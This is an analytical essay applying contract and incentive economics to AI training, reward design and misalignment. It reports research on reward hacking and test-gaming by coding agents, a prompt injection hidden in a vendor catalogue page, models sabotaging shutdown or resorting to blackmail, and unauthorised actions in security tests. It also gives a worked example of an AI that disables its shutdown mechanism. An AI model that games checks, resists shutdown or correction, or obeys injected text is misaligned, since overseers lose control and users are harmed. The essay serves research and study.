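The factor P × (1 − P) has no counterpart in a contract. If the model searches half the time, the factor is 0.25. If it searches one time in a hundred, the factor is about 0.01, so the push is about 25 times weaker. If it never searches, this method cannot teach it to search, however large the reward. An employee can start doing something new as soon as an employer offers a bonus for it.

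### What becomes of the six assumptions

A hired agent brings its own preferences to the job, but a developer can try to choose an AI agent's preferences, so they become one of the principal's decisions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how this could affect bargaining. It often pays to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are, and with AI you might be able to build one instead of having to find a suitable person. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides do this, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from making a deal.

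The assumption that the agent can refuse fails in training, because the software applies each update without asking the model. The principal therefore faces no participation constraint and need not leave the agent any minimum payoff. A deployed model can decline a task, but its tendency to decline also came from training. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, compare this with American agency law, under which an agent must follow lawful instructions but need not follow unlawful ones. They cite evidence that AI agents both miss constraints that users set and comply with requests they should refuse. A firm usually refuses because the offer was too low, so a model's refusals may instead reflect how well its training worked.

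In the contract model, the agent knows the cost of effort, bears it and tries to avoid it. When the agent is a language model, the principal pays for the effort, and the agent may not know the cost and has no obvious reason to avoid it. Cheong and colleagues report that the number of tokens a model uses on one coding task can vary by up to 30 times between runs, and that leading models underestimate their token use when asked to predict it. The principal may therefore have to worry about too much effort as well as too little.

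Whether a model can value a payment depends partly on what it has a stake in. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes an AI consultant that acts as if it had preferences, but only about its conversation with the user and the facts it is advising on, so its payoff is settled when the conversation ends. A human consultant might want the whole project to succeed because it would look good on a résumé. The AI consultant has no such reason, so a bonus that depends on the project's success would not motivate it. Immorlica and colleagues show that if developers optimise such a consultant to seem helpful at the time, a rational user may gain nothing from it, even when everything it says is accurate. Agents with tools can now observe some results of their work, but this alone does not give them a stake in those results.

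Punishment raises a similar difficulty. Agency law assumes that people are self-interested and uses that self-interest to keep them loyal. Cheong and colleagues argue that human agents behave partly because they could lose their reputation, future income, assets or freedom, while an AI agent has none of these to lose, so making it liable would not deter it. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren’t Agents*, warns against concluding that AI agents must be more loyal than people. Even an agent with no selfish motive has more than one master, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all impose rules on it.

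A fine deters people who expect it and want to avoid it, but a negative reward changes the model after it acts, and the model doesn't have to expect or dislike it. In the toy case, a reward of −1 for action A moves the logit to −0.5, exactly as a reward of 1 for action B does.

Economists are best prepared to give up the last assumption, that the principal knows what the agent wants. Hadfield and Koh say that AI agents are optimisers but that we cannot be sure what they are optimising. Some experiments have found that language models behave like textbook maximisers of expected utility, while other work has questioned whether their preferences are stable. A model's written reasoning offers some evidence of its aims, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers expect this reasoning to become less useful as models do more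 of their thinking without writing it down.

In economics, a principal who doesn't know an agent's preferences can offer a menu of contracts designed so that the agent's choice reveals them. This method relies on the agent acting consistently on its preferences. If a model's preferences shift with the wording of a prompt, its choice from the menu may reveal little about what it will do next.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

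An "incentive" for an AI system can mean at least three things. It can be a payment the system wants, a training pressure that shapes its dispositions, or resources and permissions it receives while it runs. Different parts of economic theory apply in each case.

| Meaning of "incentive" | What has to be true | Economic results that still apply | Results that no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The system wants the payment and expects to get it | Incentive and participation constraints, rents, limited liability, commitment problems | None in principle |
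| Training pressure | The training process can score the behaviour, and the model sometimes produces it | Only gaps in reward matter; better measures of behaviour help | Participation constraint, rents, extra pay for bearing risk, commitment |
| Working resources and permissions | The system can use them for whatever it is pursuing | Limits on the agent's options; the threat of losing access | The clean separation between pay and the power to act |

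If an AI model reliably acts to obtain something, that thing could serve as payment, and the contract model would need little change. The principal would have to make its promise of payment believable. Experiments are needed to determine whether current AI models behave this way, and in particular whether they pursue reward itself.

Training pressure is more like selection than a bargain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Good measurement still matters, for much the same reason as in a contract. If searching and idling succeeded almost equally often, the difference in their rewards would be much smaller than the random variation. Nobody has to compensate the model for this noise, but the developer has to train for longer or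 accept a worse model.

Training pressure is distinct from payment, but it could produce a model that seeks payment. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A model that learned such a strategy might respond to a promised reward much as an employee responds to a bonus.

Resources and permissions include computing time, access to tools and the right to act without approval. A system may find them useful without caring about them for their own sake. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats controlling an AI's motivations separately from controlling its options, and permissions mostly belong with options. Economic work on how much discretion to give an agent applies here with little change. The analogy with wages is weaker, because extra computing power or wider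 access can make an AI agent more capable of harming the principal who granted it. A plumber's pay doesn't usually expand what the plumber can do inside your house.

### Does incentive pay have any hold on an AI agent?

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so there is nothing for incentive pay to align. Yet its decisions still diverge from what the principal would have chosen.

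Their example is a purchasing agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. It gains nothing from the orders, so it is hard to see what bonus would have prevented them. Cheong and colleagues describe a similar failure in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner made an urgent-sounding request. The agents received nothing in return, whereas a human agent might do this for a bribe.

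Darapaneni and colleagues trace such failures to three gaps. First, the principal cannot write down its whole objective, so an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. Second, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, such as the text on the catalogue page. The third is hidden action, which here includes the agent's reasoning.

The first two gaps can cause losses without any conflict of interest, but the third, hidden action, probably can't. An agent with the right objective and sound information would do the principal no harm by hiding its actions. Hidden action is better understood here as the reason the other failures last. The manufacturer lost money on forty orders instead of one because nobody was checking.

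With incentive pay ruled out, Darapaneni and colleagues fall back on monitoring and on constraints built into the agent. They offer a simple model of how much to monitor. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, h the basic harm from an unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread when more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

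r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

If h is less than r, the cost is lowest at a = (r − h)/(2βh), or at full autonomy if that figure exceeds 1. Suppose a review costs 10, the basic harm is 3 and β is 1.5. The principal should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 8, the figure drops to about 8%. If the harm exceeds the cost of a review, the principal should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment. Still, the model shows that agency costs remain a useful idea even when the agent cannot be paid.

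Their claim about incentives holds for payments to a system that wants nothing, but not for training, because a developer who changes the reward can change the behaviour. A model trained to distrust instructions in catalogue pages might have ignored the vendor's text. The evidence also does not support the premise that AI agents have no interests, because it is often hard to tell what preferences training has left in a model.

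One reply is that something else could take the place of wages. Carlier and Davidson suggested computing power, and continued operation is another candidate. Suppose an AI system could use its computing time for some purpose of its own, so that a serious house search means giving up something it values at 10. It also values staying in operation at 15, and its operator will shut it down if the search fails. Success must still be worth 25 more to the system than failure, but the threat of shutdown now supplies 15 of this, so a bonus of 10 is enough.

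A system with this motive also has a reason to interfere with the shutdown. An honest search has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10. Suppose the system can disable the shutdown mechanism, which reduces its payoff by 2, and then idle. It keeps the 15 for certain and has a 40% chance of the bonus, which is worth 4 on average. Its expected payoff is then 15 + 4 − 2 = 17, so it has a stronger reason to cheat than to work.

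Tests provide some evidence that continued operation can influence what a model does, though not that models value it for its own sake. Hadfield and Koh cite one test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to turn it off, and another in which a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model that chose blackmail reasoned that shutdown would end its ability to serve the goal in its instructions. After further training, the model decided to accept the shutdown. This kind of safety training is meant to remove the motive that would let continued operation serve as a wage.

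### Does training simply write the agent's motives?

One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's article expected people to delegate to a system by setting its motivations. This works only if training can set them reliably. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, says it directly influences how Claude behaves, but also that Claude may not always live up to it.

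Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of closing that gap on older Claude models. They used fictional scenarios that give a model working as an agent a goal and an unethical way to advance it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving properly in similar scenarios, but training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its conduct in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

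Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, but has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the wider audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit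 the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training on rewards.

A trained agent seems to start with something like prior preferences, so rewards and demonstrations act on its existing tendencies, much as a contract acts on a person's existing wants. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail mainly because their safety training was mostly ordinary chat and did not cover agentic work, so the models fell back on expectations absorbed in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved machines. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet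 4 misbehaved more when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude.

Two other findings support this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and found that the models could adopt different values. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers. Removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data often failed to remove the behaviour. For some sets of prompts, dropping the examples altogether did not stop the model from blackmailing in a test scenario, but having a different model write the answers did. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

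There is also evidence that corrections can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers could already measure these problems, whereas a developer who doesn't know what has gone wrong has no such benchmark to work with.

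In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported more encouraging results seven months earlier, but the two accounts are compatible. They found methods that generalized more broadly than training directly on the test, but they used smaller or older models and a limited set of evaluations, and they did not claim that the methods would fix every kind of misbehaviour.

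Events between the two publications are a reason for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests and partly blamed poor operational security, but it also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

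A developer can change an agent's motives, which an employer usually cannot do, but has to infer the result from the agent's behaviour. Training directly on a test makes that inference harder. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it. A developer who trains away every failure on a test can therefore no longer use that test as evidence about the agent's motives.

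## What do incomplete contracts and partial measures explain about reward design?

No reward function covers everything a developer wants from a model. The economics of incomplete contracts explains why such gaps are hard to avoid. A related theory, about agents with several duties, explains why a stronger reward for the measurable part of a job can make the whole job go worse. Neither theory predicts what a trained model will do in situations the reward leaves out. Economists can often assume that a person will fall back on habit, professional norms or the law when a contract doesn't cover a situation.

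### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall far short of this. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows at the start which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it.

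*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. One of its examples is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded points, and the system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without ever finishing the race. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and match the causes of incomplete contracts to causes of bad rewards.

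| Why a contract leaves something out | Counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| A court could not verify the relevant fact | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the behaviour |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
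| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | The designer expects a third party to fill the gaps |
| One party keeps quiet about a gap that benefits it | A capable system withholds information to protect its current reward |

The last pair is the most speculative. People do not bargain with machines over rewards, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, so a system would have to be fairly advanced before it behaved this way.

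*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models. Developers often derive rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices cover only a small share of the situations a model will encounter. A model may also learn to write long answers because they score better, even when they are no more helpful. The paper also treats training as an offer that a model can reject by failing to learn. This part of the analogy fails because training does not depend on the model's consent.

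### What the economic results suggest for AI

In economic theory, the owner makes any decision that a contract does not cover. Economists recommend giving ownership to the party whose uncontracted decisions matter most. Sometimes this means selling the firm to the agent, as when the house-search firm paid up front for the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the AI equivalent is to reward a system for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network could be rewarded for the size of the network as well as for accurate tags, and penalized for bad publicity. Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. Wider measures are still proxies, because no reward function is guaranteed to include the value that nobody thought to measure. A search firm that has bought the job does collect that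 value, because it receives the full value of the house.

Three other results apply only to a system that would act to protect its aims. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from the practical ability to decide. An agent has less reason to investigate a problem if it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it, so a principal sometimes gains by staying ignorant. If advanced AI systems behaved the same way, closer human oversight might give them less reason to gather or share information.

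The second result comes from work on signalling. An employer can identify able applicants by asking for a qualification that less able people find harder to obtain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one when a person's choice replaces its own. A willingness to ask for human input could therefore be evidence of alignment. They also note that a misaligned system could get around this test by asking only about decisions where it has little to lose.

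Renegotiating a contract usually means paying the agent to accept the change, and the old contract determines how much the agent can demand. Similarly, an AI system committed to its original reward might not let anyone correct that reward unless it got something in return. It might welcome the correction if it was unsure what its reward should be, because it would learn more about the right one.

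### What fills the gaps in a human contract?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main claim is more about law and custom than economics. Suppose a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but later a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if their contract did not mention vases either.

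The person does so because the written terms are only part of the contract. Anyone who breaks the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply unwritten terms, and because both parties know this, they can sign an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI alignment will also need support from norms outside the reward function.

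They think writing out a list of norms for an AI system would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, but not if those patients regard the vase as sacred. The system would instead need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions when choosing what to do.

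Language models have made more obvious progress on prediction. They learn from an enormous amount of text about law, manners and morality, although Stanczak and colleagues note that the values they pick up are predominantly Western. Getting a model to give those predictions weight is harder, and written principles are meant to help. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its answers using a short list of principles, and developers train it on the results. Stanczak and colleagues compare this to the way legal systems turn broad values into rules that apply to new cases.

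The evidence on whether written principles fill the gap is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues, whose experiments the previous section described, found that training on principled explanations improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a harder test, in which character training on written principles did not prevent cheating. The researchers gave this training to versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, then trained them on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. They measured cheating on other coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

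The researchers deliberately rewarded misbehaviour, so their result suggests that a reward can override principles that it contradicts. It does not show that principles are useless when the reward merely leaves something out. A court can refuse to enforce a contract term that pays someone to break the law, but in training, a bad reward keeps shaping the model's behaviour until a developer notices the problem.

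Written principles also lack an independent interpreter. If the power plant and the mine disagree about what "pure" means, an independent court can settle the dispute. But an AI developer usually writes the principles, judges whether the model has followed them and decides when to revise them. The closest counterpart to a court would be an outside body that could rule on unclear cases and make the developer retrain the model accordingly.

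### Paying for only part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a principal can measure only some of an agent's duties. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills that the tests measured.

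A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u, and that the value to the school is

√m + √u

The square roots mean that each extra hour on the same task adds less than the one before. Splitting the 10 hours evenly is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If the school pays only for m and the teacher cares only about pay, the teacher spends all 10 hours on m and the value falls to √10, or about 3.16. A flat salary might lead the teacher to work less, but even 6 hours, divided evenly, would be worth 2√3, or about 3.46. Weak incentives can therefore produce more value than strong ones, even when they lead to less work.

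Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a building contractor whose client can measure timely completion but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, and the contractor finds an hour on either task equally hard, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They also find that a principal can do better by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or by restricting what an agent may do instead of paying more for what it should do.

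Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less strongly than they could. For example, a self-driving car needs to arrive quickly and cooperate with other drivers, but cooperation is harder to measure than speed. A strong reward for speed could outweigh any weak signal the designer has for cooperation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on an assumption that they state openly. They suppose that people enjoy work up to a point, so an agent on a fixed wage still does some, and that an agent who doesn't mind how to divide the time will do what the principal prefers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a counterpart of this assumption into a model of AI. In their model, λ is the degree to which the reward drives an agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ is the degree to which the agent has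 taken on the principal's own aims. If the principal gives a task weight w and the reward gives it weight r, the agent acts as if the weights were:

- measured task: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured task: (1 − λ)w

The agent works on the unmeasured task only because of the aims it has adopted. In the 10-hour example, with w = 1 for both tasks, λ = 0.5 and r = 1, the agent spends 8 hours on m and 2 on u, for a value of 4.24. If the designer triples r, the agent spends about 9.4 hours on m and the value drops to 3.83. If r stays at 1 but λ rises to 0.9, the value drops from 4.24 to 3.46.

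Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. This follows quickly from their assumptions that the evaluation omits something and that the reward influences the agent. They also argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem, because one number carries too little information about many qualities. But the single score √m + √u would produce the even split. The outcome depends on how closely the score follows what the principal values.

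Wang and Huang's most useful prediction is that as an agent gains tools, a growing share of its work will go unmeasured unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs of tools. Each pair can interact in ways that need checking, and going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Wang and Huang propose an experiment to test this prediction but have not run it.

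### When does an incomplete proxy do real damage?

In the 10-hour example, the school still gets 3.16 from a badly designed reward, so its loss is limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which the loss is unlimited. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can. The robot has no other aims, which corresponds to λ = 1 in Wang and Huang's model.

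Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The 10-hour example fails the second condition because the teacher cannot spend less than zero hours on u.

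One example of the model is a system that recommends content online. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The best outcome sets each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, total value rose at first and later fell below its starting point. The same thing happened with every other pair of attributes, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to keep using.

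Slight errors in the reward weights can also misalign an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the agent can earn more on average by staying there forever.

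Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, which is hard when nobody can list those attributes. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes the person currently cares about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. It also requires the person to notice which neglected attribute has become important, and a person who overlooked that attribute when writing the first proxy may overlook it again.

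### Evidence from coding agents

Software is a good place to look for these effects because developers increasingly rely on automated tests to judge more code than they can read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

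All the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many scored much lower on the hidden ones. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and some search methods widened it.

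Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much reward hacking occurred. The memorised compiler is a clear example, but an agent whose features work separately and fail together may have tried to build the whole system and lacked the skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with ability being part of the problem. A developer who relies on the visible tests can't tell the two failures apart, and the multitask model explains why neither shows up in the score. A remedy for one may not help with the other, because changing the reward won't immediately supply a missing skill.

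Other experiments offer agents an obvious way to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test examples that nearly duplicated the training data. Judges classed the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, so reminding agents of the unwritten terms did little to make them comply.

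Gaps in measurement create the opportunity to cheat, and a model's dispositions affect whether and how it takes that opportunity. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that the task largely determined whether any cheating occurred. No agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, whereas auditors flagged most runs on a test of tool use. But where cheating was possible, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run, while two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. The models also cheated differently. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training examples based on the test questions they had failed, whereas the GPT models tended to rerun the same method with different random seeds and keep the best score.

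### Where the parallel breaks

A model differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher mainly in where its dispositions come from. A teacher on a fixed salary may still teach creative thinking out of habit or professional pride, motives the teacher had before taking the job. A model's nearest equivalents come from training. The training counterpart of a fixed salary is the same reward for every answer, which on average teaches the model nothing. A developer who wants weaker incentives therefore has to train less on the measurable task, which may make the model less capable.

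Reward can also change the dispositions that are supposed to cover what the reward leaves out. Wang and Huang hold λ fixed when they work out how an agent responds to a reward, but rewarding cheating during training may raise λ, as the experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* suggest. Developers can also try to lower λ by training the model to care about the unmeasured work.

The theory's account of ownership and renegotiation applies less well to AI. In Hart's example, the power plant's owner may decide not to build next to the mine because the mine's owner could later demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. The plant's owner could avoid this by buying the mine, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner could take the gains. The theory weighs one side's reluctance to invest against the other's. An AI developer already controls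 its model and can change the reward without the model's agreement, and there is little sign that a model holds back effort for fear that someone will take the proceeds.

Even for contracts between people, economists disagree about whether incompleteness makes ownership matter. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could often achieve the same result as ownership by writing a procedure into the contract that fines false claims. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a procedure, and concludes that economists must drop the theory's assumption of full rationality.

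Hadfield and Koh still call incomplete contracts a close analogy for the difficulty of specifying rewards, and the analogy is close when it comes to what causes the gaps. The economic remedies would become more relevant if a system could resist changes to its reward. Its developer might then have to offer it something in return for accepting a correction, and would face much the same problem as the power plant.

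## Do language models respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

Language models only partly meet the theory's assumptions. Many give consistent answers about which outcomes they prefer, but promising them those outcomes does not make them work better. When a prompt sets out a payoff rule, some models follow it almost exactly. In one training run at OpenAI, a model's behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded.

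Contract theory assumes that an agent's preferences do not shift with the wording of an offer, that its choice varies with the contract, and that it bears a hidden cost it would like to avoid. An experiment can support one of these assumptions without testing the others.

### An early experiment with a shopping agent

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, ran one of the first principal-agent experiments on language models, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. Each model played a shop's chatbot, instructed to act in the customer's best interests but also to be deeply committed to the oil company Shell and its profits. The customer had $50,000 and preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol-driven Porsche for $50,000. The model had to buy one and explain its choice, and Phelps and Ranson varied whether the customer, Shell, both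 or neither would see the explanation.

GPT-4 bought the Porsche in nearly every run. GPT-3.5 bought it in 62% to 77% of runs when Shell would see the explanation, and almost never when Shell would not. Whether the customer would see the explanation made little difference. In a control experiment, the chatbot had to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy every time.

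Phelps and Ranson took these results as clear evidence of a principal-agent conflict. The film result is better explained by prior training and an instruction that favored the same choice. In the car experiment, the conflict came from the prompt. Phelps and Ranson meant the text about Shell to stand in for values that a developer would normally train into a model. Adding such text is a reasonable way to create an agent with a second loyalty, but it cannot show that the model had interests of its own, because a model that gave most weight to the longest and most emphatic instruction would also have bought the Porsche.

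GPT-3.5's behaviour looks more like the hidden-action problem, because it was loyal to Shell only when Shell could check. Yet Shell could neither reward nor punish it, so it had no contract to respond to. Phelps and Ranson left incentives to future work and acknowledged that their design did not separate hidden action from hidden information. The pattern also almost disappeared in GPT-4, the more capable model.

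### Do models have stable preferences?

The strongest case for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and repeated it to estimate how often a model chose each outcome. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

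P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means a single ranking, plus some noise, explains the choices. The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems, including some that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others.

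Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested that last finding. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose the neutral option in 100% of comparisons once they added one. They also gave five models ordinary opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the results by more than the typical difference between real countries. They concluded that a model's answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

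GPT-4o may have answered neutrally because it had no preference between countries, or because training had taught it to answer that all lives count equally. In the second case, a forced choice could uncover a real tendency. The difference matters less for a principal hoping to use the ranking in a contract, because an agent at work usually has more than two options, and the ranking disappeared when a third was added.

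Tests on newer models have not settled the dispute. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models directly about their preferences and let them answer that they had none or that it depended on the circumstances, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested more directly whether a single ranking with noise could explain models' choices. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and those choices come from one ranking with independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule significantly on every dataset, including one of moral dilemmas, so noise alone cannot explain the inconsistencies.

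Models choose more consistently on other subjects. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to choose between films. With sampling randomness set to zero, their average consistency was at least 95.9%, and their choices also passed the test that choices in the moral dilemmas had failed. For the four larger models, rankings from similarly worded questions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Stability also varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a choice between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

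Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closest to testing the kind of choice that contract theory describes. They asked twelve models to pick investments with different expected returns and risks. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and they ranked the rest consistently. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. The order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable, and these shifts in strength affected its choices only when it was close to indifferent.

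This weakness matters because the cheapest contract that works, such as the bonus of 25 in the house search, leaves the agent exactly indifferent. If the agent's choices near that point depend on the order of the options, the buyer would have to pay well over 25 to be safe, and the agent's rent would rise.

All twelve models were risk-averse to differing degrees, and Buchanan and Foster could train one of them to a chosen level of risk aversion. The experiment measured the models' choices about an imaginary portfolio, not about anything they would receive, so it does not show that models would need extra pay to accept an uncertain bonus, as risk-averse people do.

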